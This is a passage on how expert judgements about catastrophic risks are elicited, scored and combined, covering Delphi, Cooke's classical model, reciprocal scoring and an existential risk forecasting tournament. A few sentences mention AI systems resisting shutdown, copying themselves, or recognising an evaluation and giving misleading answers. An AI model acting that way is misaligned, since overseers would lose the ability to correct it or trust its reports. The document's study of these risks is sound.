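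A late median date is therefore a weak reason to wait, and an early one is a weak reason to adopt measures that make sense only if the date is right. Mowshowitz, who thinks superintelligence could arrive in 2027, says a plan is not good if it assumes more time than that, or if it relies on the decisive events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

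## How can experts' judgements be collected and combined?

Well-informed people often disagree about a new technology, as forecasters did after reading METR's report in November 2026. A government that wants to use their opinions has to decide whom to ask, how to ask them, and what to do when their answers differ. Asking the experts to agree on a single answer in a meeting tends to work badly, because the most senior or most confident person has too much influence. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for asking experts for probabilities and combining their answers. It takes time, which adds to J in the timing condition, and its results are hardest to check for events that have never happened.

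### Delphi and IDEA

The Delphi method came from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that then worked mainly for the Air Force. In the early 1950s, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs Soviet planners would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The experts never met, but answered five questionnaires about a week apart. Between rounds, the organisers gave them facts and arguments from the others without naming anyone. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and the last from 167 to 360.

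In most later versions, organisers send a panel some questions, collect answers and reasons, and return an anonymous summary, usually the median and the spread. The experts then revise their answers. After two to four rounds, the organisers report the final median and any remaining disagreement. The process took months by post but can take a few weeks online.

Around 2000, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi and found it more accurate than an average of people's first answers in 12 of 16 comparisons, and more accurate than ordinary discussion in five of eight. Many of these experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, so they are weaker evidence about experts judging a new technology. The answers can also converge because people give in to the majority rather than because they have learned anything. In a large RAND Delphi study in 1964, participants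 expected both controlled fusion power and a crewed landing on Mars in the mid-1980s.

Researchers at the University of Melbourne developed a variant called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts first study the question and answer it alone. They then see one another's answers and discuss them openly, mainly to find out whether they have understood the question differently or know different facts. Each expert then makes a second estimate in private, without having to agree with the group, and the organisers combine these estimates.

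IDEA also reduces overconfidence by having each expert estimate a number in four steps. She gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident she is that the truth lies between the two limits. Suppose her limits are 10 and 50, her best guess is 20, and she is 60% confident. To compare her answer with other experts', the organisers can use a rough rule to convert it to a 90% range. They multiply the distance from her best guess to each limit by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives a range of 5 to 65. An exercise usually takes a few weeks. It fails if the panel shares a mistake, because discussion cannot supply knowledge that nobody in the group has.

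### Horizon scanning

Delphi and IDEA start with a given question, whereas horizon scanning is used to find questions that people ought to be asking. Horizon scanning is meant to shorten delays such as the 14 years between John Bohannon's article on mirror cells and the first collective judgement about them.

The conservation biologist William Sutherland and his colleagues have run a yearly scan for developments that few people have noticed since 2009. Each participant proposes several. The group scores the long list anonymously for novelty and importance, discusses the highest-scoring items at a meeting, and scores them again. After several months, the group publishes a list of about 15 issues. Ten years after the first list, Sutherland and his colleagues judged that at least five of its issues had become widely important, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat.

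A list like this contains no probabilities, so a government can use it to decide what to study but not how much to spend on prevention. It is also hard to evaluate, because reviewers can count how many listed issues became important but have no complete list of those the participants missed.

### Forecasting tournaments and the Brier score

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions, and the outcomes later show who forecasts well. The best-known tournament began in 2011, when IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, asked competing teams hundreds of questions about world events. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, which coined the name "superforecasters" for its most accurate volunteers.

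Organisers usually score forecasts with the Brier score,

(f − o)²,

where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. If the true probability is p, the average score will be

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The forecaster controls only the second part, which is smallest when f equals p. She therefore does best by stating what she really believes.

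The Brier score is much less useful for rare events. If the true chance of an event is 70%, a forecast of 60% worsens the score by an average of 0.01 per question. If the true chance is one in 1,000, a forecast of one in 100 is ten times too high but worsens the score by only about 0.00008. A tournament scored this way would need a very large number of questions to identify who is good at judging small risks.

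The mathematician Roger Cooke has another objection, which *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) illustrates with a coin. Someone who gives heads a 50% chance on every toss gets the same total score after 100 heads as after 50 heads and 50 tails, although 100 heads would show that she was badly wrong about the coin. Her score alone doesn't reflect this, but a tournament compares people. After 100 heads, a rival who had said 90% each time would easily beat her, scoring 0.01 on each toss instead of 0.25.

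Finding skilled forecasters takes a year or more, because the events they forecast have to happen first. Once found, they can answer a new question in days. A government can therefore reduce J by recruiting them before it needs them. However, most tournament questions have deadlines within about a year, and there is much less evidence that the winners are good at predicting events decades ahead.

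### Prediction markets

A prediction market lets people bet on a question, usually by trading a contract that pays one dollar if an event happens. If the contract costs 20 cents and a trader thinks the event has a 30% chance, she expects to gain 10 cents by buying it. Her purchase helps push the price up, so the price becomes a rough estimate of the probability. The price can change within minutes of new information.

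In a 2015 study by Anna Dreber and colleagues, psychologists traded in prediction markets for two weeks on whether other researchers would be able to reproduce published psychology experiments. The market prices predicted the right result in 29 of 41 cases, or 71%, compared with 58% for a survey of the same people.

Prediction markets work badly for distant events because traders' money is tied up until the contracts pay out. If traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a contract that pays a dollar in thirty years is worth only about 23 cents today, even if the event is certain. Markets are even less useful for estimating the risk of extinction. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, and people betting on survival have little reason to account for the risk, because they would have no use for the money if they lost.

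### Averaging probabilities

After collecting experts' probabilities, organisers must choose how to combine them. Suppose five experts put the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 5% and 40%. Their mean is 9.4% and their median is 1%. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 1% becomes 1/99. Multiplying the five odds, taking the fifth root and converting back to a probability gives 2.0%. The table also shows the results if the lowest answer falls from 0.1% to 0.0001%.

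| Rule | Original answers | Lowest answer 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Median | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 2.0% | 0.5% |

The highest answer largely determines the mean, and a tiny answer can pull down the average of the odds. The median is less sensitive to both, which is useful if the 40% came from someone careless or looking for attention. But using the median would also mean ignoring an expert who said 40% because only she had seen a secret test result. The mean makes sense if one of the five has the right view and nobody knows which.

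The right rule also depends on how much evidence the experts share. Suppose two experts begin with even odds and each learns something that triples the odds, so both say 75%. The combined answer should still be 75% if they learned the same thing, but if they learned two independent things, the odds should be nine to one, or 90%. No average of their answers can give 90%, so some forecasters push the average further from 50%. This can go badly wrong, because they cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the experts have different evidence.

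Combining experts' ranges takes more care. If one expert is sure a quantity is between 10 and 20, and another is sure it is between 80 and 90, averaging the ends gives a range of 45 to 55, which both consider impossible. Averaging their probabilities instead gives each original range a probability of one half. Colson and Cooke report that averaging the ends tends to produce overconfident ranges. In 18 of 33 studies, a standard statistical test would have rejected the averaged ranges as inaccurate.

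### Cooke's classical model

All these averages count the experts equally. Cooke developed his classical model in the late 1980s to give more weight to experts who do better on a test. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) list its uses in public health, aviation safety and earthquake engineering, and during the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

The test consists of seed questions from the experts' field. The analysts know the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives three numbers that she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible values into four ranges. If she is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers will fall in the four ranges, respectively.

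With 20 seed questions, the expected numbers are 1, 9, 9 and 1. Suppose the first expert gets exactly these numbers, but the second is overconfident.

| Where the true answer fell | Expected | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% point | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Between the 5% and 50% points | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Between the 50% and 95% points | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Above the 95% point | 1 | 1 | 4 |
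| Calibration score | | 1 | about 0.006 |

To calculate the score, let N be the number of seed questions, sₖ the share of answers that fell in range k, and pₖ the expected share. The analysts compute

T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ).

The sum is the relative entropy, a measure of how far the observed shares are from the expected ones. It is zero for the first expert. For the second,

T = 40 × [2 × 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.05) + 2 × 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.45)] ≈ 12.4.

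The calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds T. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. The score is 1 for the first expert and about 0.006 for the second.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores informativeness. Analysts first set a background range for each question, wide enough to include everyone's numbers and the true answer, plus 10% on each side. If rₖ is the share of that background taken up by range k, the information score for the question is

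I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ),

and the analysts average it over all the questions. On a background from 0 to 100, answers of 5, 50 and 95 score 0. Answers of 25, 50 and 75 score about 0.37, and answers of 45, 50 and 55 score about 1.76.

An expert's weight is her calibration score multiplied by her information score. If the first expert typically gives answers like 25–75 and the second gives answers like 45–55, their weights are 0.37 and about 0.01. The second expert gets less than 3% of the total weight, although her ranges are much narrower. The analysts also ignore anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off, which they choose to give the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. They then use the weights to average the experts' probabilities for the question they really want to answer.

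Miscalibration lowers the score more when there are more questions. With ten seed questions and the same shares, the second expert's score would be about 0.10 instead of 0.006, because ten questions are weaker evidence that she is overconfident. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes that extra questions measure experts better but take more of their time. Answering the questions may take each expert less than a day, but finding good ones and running the study usually takes the analysts months.

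### Do performance weights improve forecasts?

Experts are worth testing because their accuracy varies widely. In *Expert elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. In their 2017 paper on the same studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. The scores seem to reflect knowledge to some extent, since teachers at a technical institute did better than their students on technical questions in an earlier experiment by Cooke and Louis Goossens.

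Performance weights also tended to beat equal weights on questions that had not been used to set them. Colson and Cooke first scored the combined forecasts on the same seed questions that had set the weights, and performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. This is a weak test, since the weights were chosen to suit those questions. They therefore calculated the weights from 80% of the seed questions and tested the forecasts on the other 20%, for every possible split. Performance weights still won in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result like that would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 times.

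Performance-weighted forecasts had the advantage because their ranges were narrower. On the questions held back, they were about twice as informative as the equally weighted forecasts, but somewhat less well calibrated. A user who mainly fears being overconfident about a catastrophe might therefore prefer equal weights. The results also varied between studies. In one from San Diego, equal weights did better no matter how the researchers divided the questions.

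Robert Clemen, an early critic of performance weighting, removed one seed question at a time and tested the weighted forecast on it. In 2008 he reported that performance weights did better than equal weights in nine of 14 studies, a result that could easily be due to chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but none when they expanded the set to 40.

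Cooke replied that removing one question biases the test. Suppose that one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The two experts get equal weight, so their combined forecast is 50%. If the tester removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the forecast for heads rises to 68%. The tester then scores this forecast on the removed tail. Each removal shifts weight towards whoever did worst on the removed question. The objection is sound, but less serious when the tester removes several questions at once.

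*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes another criticism, that Cooke and Goossens compared methods by calibration times information, the same formula that sets the weights. Holding back questions for testing does not solve this. Colson and Cooke cite better evidence from an earlier analysis that used a different measure. In 74% of 75 million out-of-sample predictions, the true value was closer to the performance-weighted median than to the equally weighted one. These predictions came from a few dozen studies and overlapped heavily, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

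A more recent objection is that the chi-square calculation treats the seeds as independent, although analysts often ask about the same quantity in several places or years. In one study of political violence, eight of the 21 seeds were the numbers of terrorist attacks in different regions in 2016. An unexpected worldwide surge would put most of those eight answers above an expert's 95% points, and her one mistake would be counted as several. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) estimated that the 20 seeds in a study of oil and economic growth contained about as much information as 11 independent ones. With a correction of that size, the second expert in the example above would score about 0.08 instead of 0.006.

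Calleo also found in simulations that correcting the scores did not improve the combined forecasts and often made them slightly worse. The cut-off mattered more. With it, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and the forecasts were little better than with equal weights. Without it, the error was 13% to 19% lower than with equal weights. In Colson and Cooke's studies, the cut-off had clearly helped on the seeds used to choose it, but overfitting is most likely in that comparison. For a new hazard, it is probably safer to use performance weights without letting one or two people decide the answer.

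### Seed questions for an unprecedented technology

Nobody can write seed questions about past extinctions caused by technology, so analysts need related questions with known answers. This can work for a new event that resembles familiar ones. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), an analyst tested experts on past changes in food prices, then asked them to predict prices after the United Kingdom left the European Union. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment* describes a study of whether two invasive fish species could settle in Lake Erie. The weighted forecast did somewhat worse on questions held back from the weighting than on those used to set the weights, but it still beat a simple average.

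Analysts could test mirror-life experts by asking them to predict unpublished measurements of how immune cells respond to single mirror molecules. For engineered viruses, they could use laboratory accident records that the experts have not seen. For AI, they could ask how the next systems will score on existing tests, or how much an AI system will help novices in an experiment whose results are not yet out. Researchers could collect most of these answers within months.

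Seed questions usually leave out the hardest part of the main question. Someone may predict test scores very well and still be wrong about whether an AI system would resist shutdown, or whether a government would respond in time. Seed questions about AI progress are also likely to depend on one another. METR's report in November 2026 described a general acceleration that would have surprised most experts on many such questions at once. Calleo shows that with a correlation of at least 0.25 between all the seed questions, even thousands of them contain no more information than about 15 independent ones.

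Twenty seed questions also provide little evidence of how well an expert judges small probabilities. They can show whether the truth falls outside her 90% ranges much more than one time in ten, but even a perfect score barely helps to determine whether her "one in a million" should be one in a thousand. Seed questions are therefore good for identifying overconfident experts, but they cannot validate a very low estimate of existential risk.

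### Reciprocal scoring

When an outcome will come too late to score forecasts against it, organisers can reward forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. Ezra Karger, Tetlock and colleagues proposed this method, called reciprocal scoring, in 2021. The organisers recruit two groups of skilled forecasters and keep them apart. Each person predicts the other group's median answer, and the organisers reward those who come closest. Because both groups have the same evidence and the same task but cannot coordinate, the most natural answer for everyone is their honest best estimate.

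Karger and colleagues first tested this method on questions whose answers they could later check, and found that its forecasts were about as accurate as those produced with ordinary scoring. They then used it to estimate how many people would die of COVID-19 under different policies. Nobody could observe all of these outcomes, because a government can follow only one set of policies at a time. The Forecasting Research Institute later used the method in a tournament on extinction risk. The method can produce a result in weeks, even for a question about the year 2100.

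But reciprocal scoring rewards errors that the groups share. Suppose that both groups rely on the same flawed study and put a risk at 1%, while one forecaster knows about the flaw and believes the risk is 5%. Under an ordinary Brier score, she would do best to say 5%. Under reciprocal scoring she does best to say 1%, so the people who asked the question don't learn what she knows. The groups may also settle on a well-known published figure because they expect others to know it. Close agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

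Organisers can reduce the problem by mixing in questions that will soon have answers, without telling forecasters which scoring method applies to each question. They can also collect written reasons and read the unusual ones, which lets dissenters be heard but doesn't reward them for being right.

### How AI risk modellers use expert judgement

Most of these problems appear in current work on AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, estimates the damage that criminals could do with AI. The researchers divide a cyberattack into steps and estimate the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step, and the resulting loss. They use IDEA for the quantities they cannot measure.

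The researchers show experts a task from a standard test and ask them to imagine an AI system that reliably solves tasks up to that difficulty but usually fails at harder ones. The experts estimate how likely an attacker using that system would be to complete a given step. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty, so the researchers can later use a new system's test results to find the matching estimate without starting again. Superforecasters join the discussion to question the experts' reasoning.

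To combine the answers, the researchers simulate the attack many times. In each run, they choose one expert at random and use only that person's estimates. Every expert is equally likely to be chosen, so all are weighted equally. Using one expert per run also avoids combining one expert's view of the first step with another's incompatible view of the second.

As a check, the researchers secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, along with the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. This suggests that a good reviewer notices large mistakes, but the check involved only one reviewer and did not test whether the other nine probabilities were right.

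The process can take each expert up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model. If AI capabilities double every four months, they grow by about a fifth in that month. This is acceptable for one model, but a government would need many, and few people know both AI and the relevant hazard well. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) had a similar shortage in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, where they rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities for responding to an AI emergency because they ran out of working hours.

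*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists. The participants thought superforecasters might partly replace scarce experts, but it is not yet known whether such generalists can judge, for example, how much a certain AI skill helps with one step of a cyberattack. They also doubted that more detailed models would always be better. A model with five uncertain quantities has ten possible links between pairs, and a model with ten has 45. Most models ignore these links, even though an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

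A cheaper option is to have AI play the experts. Murray and colleagues gave a language model five invented biographies, such as the leader of a team that tests companies' defences by attacking them, and averaged its answers. The estimates rose when the AI system in the question could solve harder tasks, and changed sensibly when the attackers or defenders became more skilled. Using two different tests of similar skills changed the estimates by at most 3.6 percentage points.

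These checks show that the answers are consistent, not that they are accurate. The simulated estimates also followed the pattern of only one of two groups of human experts, so the human estimates did not provide a clear standard either. The same model, with the same training and gaps, produces the answers for all five biographies, so they are not five independent opinions. In one comparison, the simulated estimates of how much AI would help attackers were considerably lower than the human experts' estimates. The human experts may have been wrong, but underestimating the danger would be more worrying than overestimating it.

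The workshop participants also worried about circularity, since the system giving the estimate is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. A future model might recognise such an evaluation and give misleading answers. Even if its forecasts were better than people's, policymakers might reasonably hesitate to rely on them. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining simulated and human estimates, but add that nobody can yet compare either with real catastrophes, because none of the events in question has happened.

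The most practical check is to test predictions about smaller outcomes. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before experiments measure how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. The results would serve as seed questions for both human and simulated experts.

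## How far can experts' estimates of extinction risk be trusted?

Well-known AI researchers put the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, known as "p(doom)", at anything from almost zero to near certainty. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who says 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, who says less than 1%. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard way to calculate p(doom), so each estimate depends on one person's assumptions about how fast AI will improve, how hard it will be to control and how well governments will respond. "Doom" itself can mean extinction, a permanent loss of human control or the collapse of civilisation.

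Formal elicitation should do better than this, because every expert answers the same question and has to give reasons. The largest formal elicitation on extinction risk took place in 2022, and some of its short-range questions now have answers.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. But her table shows 88 superforecasters answering the question on AI extinction, so she may have swapped the two figures. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate or existential risk in general.

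Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes the four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and then everyone revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated and revised again.
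4. Each merged team saw the forecasts and arguments of other teams, and its members made their final forecasts.

Most participants spent dozens of hours on the exercise. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates. For later dates, they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict one another's forecasts. They also paid for written arguments that persuaded others or improved their forecasts.

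A "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The table gives the median final forecasts for 2100.

| Risk by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

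Only 29 AI experts answered the question on AI extinction, so a few people could have moved their median a long way.

The two groups disagreed even more about the near future. The superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030 at one in a million, while the experts put it at one in 5,000, which is 200 times higher. The experts' estimate was 37 times higher than the superforecasters' for 2050 and eight times higher for 2100. The groups therefore disagreed partly about when AI might become so dangerous, not only about whether it will.

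### Why nobody was persuaded

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had money to gain by sharing their best arguments. Hardly anyone moved their estimate towards the other side's, even though learning that an equally careful person puts a risk eight times higher is a reason to move at least part of the way. The organisers went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most gave the same answers as before.

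Karger and colleagues suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, since they would never be proved wrong. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the distant future, and overestimated how worried the others were. But anyone who thinks that only much more advanced systems will be dangerous would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The explanation also has to account for the superforecasters, who changed their forecasts just as little.

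The format may have been partly to blame. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI. He thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions, and he noticed nobody in his part of the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning. In comments on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, other participants said they had mostly exchanged written notes with strangers. One remembered usually waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten the details.

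The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. And 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who finished may have been the most interested in the subject. The 3% is therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. But it isn't necessarily too high, because the medians in AI Impacts' much larger surveys were higher, though for a broader outcome than extinction.

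### The first answers

Of the 172 questions the institute counts in the tournament, 38 had known outcomes by mid-2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

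But the individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

This result is less damaging than it sounds, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules predict both very well. A rule that always predicts no change is exactly right whenever a catastrophe is avoided, but it is useless for predicting one that occurs.

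The participants made their largest mistakes on technology. They expected too little of AI and too much of green energy.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the score AI reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% | Happened |
| Chance of the score AI reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% | Happened |
| Chance of the score AI reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | Happened |
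| Chance of gold-level AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50/kg | $3.50/kg | $7.50/kg |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

On each of the four AI questions, the experts had given the actual result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters had. Together, the four results probably favour the experts by a ratio much nearer to that for a single question than to 65 to one, which is roughly the product of all four ratios. Multiplying the ratios would be valid only if the results were independent, and they are not, since faster progress in language models probably explains most of them.

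The superforecasters did better on the climate questions. The six results suggest that the experts in each field expected their technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did. The experts' forecasts were more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen and carbon capture. Six questions are too few to establish this pattern, but they make it hard to claim that either group understands technology better in general.

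### What short-range accuracy says about extinction

The institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of the long-range risks, hoping to learn whose estimates to believe. All the correlations were close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest.

This is a weak test, because the participants differed so little in accuracy. When nearly everyone is about equally good, a ranking by accuracy over 38 questions is mostly luck, so it will correlate only weakly with anything else. The result therefore doesn't justify dismissing the worried experts as people who get ordinary questions wrong, or preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% because of their record in this tournament. It is still unknown whether skill at forecasting the next three years helps in forecasting the next 75.

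The superforecasters' own reasoning implies that their surprise about AI should still raise their estimates somewhat. In a survey after the tournament, respondents estimated the risk if artificial general intelligence, defined as cheap AI able to replace human labour completely, arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports that this assumption raised the median estimate of human extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts who did. The superforecasters had given artificial general intelligence only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. Someone who now thinks that nearly certain, but otherwise agrees with them, should put the risk at about 1%, which is more than four times their original figure but only a sixth of the experts' figure on the same assumption. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what very capable AI would do,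 and the tournament has produced no evidence on that so far.

More results are due in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

### Forecasts over decades

Philip Tetlock, one of the tournament's designers, had spent much of his career testing whether experts can forecast far ahead. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts over almost 20 years. Experts divided ten points between three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*). Most had doctorates, and on average they had 12 years of experience. They barely did better than someone who gave each outcome a one-third chance. But they easily beat undergraduates, whose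 forecasts were terrible, so the result doesn't prove that expertise is worthless, as people often say it does (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*).

Very few long-range forecasts can be scored. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that old ones are often too vague to judge, or depend on statistics that nobody collects any more. Tetlock avoided this problem by asking experts precise questions in 1988 and 1997 and waiting. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analyses the probabilities they gave for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions were about things that seldom change, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders.

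A country usually needs years of visible preparation to build a nuclear bomb, and a specialist knows what to look for. Borders may depend more on sudden political collapses, like that of the Soviet Union three years after the first forecasts. If this explains the difference, specialists should help most with technologies that must pass through observable stages. But the study covers only two subjects, and in both, forecasters could look at several earlier cases, which nobody can do for human extinction.

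### Why rare risks resist scoring

Suppose that one forecaster puts the risk of a global catastrophe at 0.1% a year and another puts it at 1%. The chance of ten years without one is

0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99.0% for the first forecaster, and

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90.4% for the second.

If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the first forecaster will have given that outcome a probability only 1.09 times as high as the second did. An observer who initially thought them equally likely to be right should then favour the first by 52% to 48%. The observer would have to wait about 254 years without a catastrophe to favour her by ten to one, assuming that the risk stayed constant.

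The tournament's figures are even harder to separate. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving AI until 2100, and the experts gave it 97%. If humanity does survive, an observer who began by thinking either figure equally likely to be right would be only 50.7% confident in the superforecasters' figure. According to Astral Codex Ten, everyone in the tournament was clever enough to see that survival would prove little.

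The track record of extinction forecasts is one-sided. Each year without an extinction slightly favours the lower estimates, and after an extinction nobody would be left to score the higher ones. For catastrophes that leave survivors, the evidence would eventually correct this bias, but only after terrible harm.

People are also bad at expressing very small probabilities. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction, those who answered in odds, such as "one in a million", gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. A reader of the tournament report asked whether the same effect might explain the experts' figures. An employee of the institute replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible, because they had thought about the subject before or worked with probabilities regularly. That is plausible, but a small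 part of a million-fold effect would be enough to explain an eight-fold disagreement.

The tournament's designers knew scoring would be difficult. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) described a trade-off between how soon a question can be scored and how much it matters, since the important questions will take decades to score. They proposed reciprocal scoring and practice at judging probabilities below 1% as partial answers.

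The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts also gave lower estimates of risk. Among the best fifth, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, though that group of experts had only five people. This would matter if people who are good at predicting opinions were also good at predicting events a century ahead, which nobody has been able to check. Hadshar notes that the superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known.

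### Looking for a question that would settle it

If the final outcome cannot decide between two views, an earlier event might. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 22 participants in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were AI specialists worried about catastrophe, whom the institute found through the effective altruism community and the staff of its funder, Open Philanthropy. Over eight weeks, the participants read, wrote and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

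The worried participants' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussion had little to do with even these small changes. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI after GPT-4. The institute had picked people who strongly disagreed, so the gap between the two groups is wider than it would be between typical experts and typical forecasters.

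The participants' main task was to find "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's minds about 2100. The institute gives an example of how to measure one. A worried participant puts the risk at 25%. She thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring event by 2030 that would lower her estimate to 6.2%. If it doesn't happen, her estimate has to rise to 29.7%, because what she believes now must equal the average of what she might believe later:

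0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

The same arithmetic explains why good cruxes are rare. If both sides agree on how likely an event is, neither expects its own estimate of the risk to change on average, so the average gap between their estimates stays the same unless the outcome would reverse which one is higher. A crux can be expected to narrow the gap only if the two sides also disagree about how likely the event is, so that the outcome will surprise one of them.

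One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would discover by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, the answer was expected to narrow the disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Questions about economic growth and most AI capabilities were expected to narrow it even less. The worried participants' views depended mostly on whether researchers would learn to control AI's goals, and the sceptics' views on whether AI would actually seek power or help to create lethal technologies.

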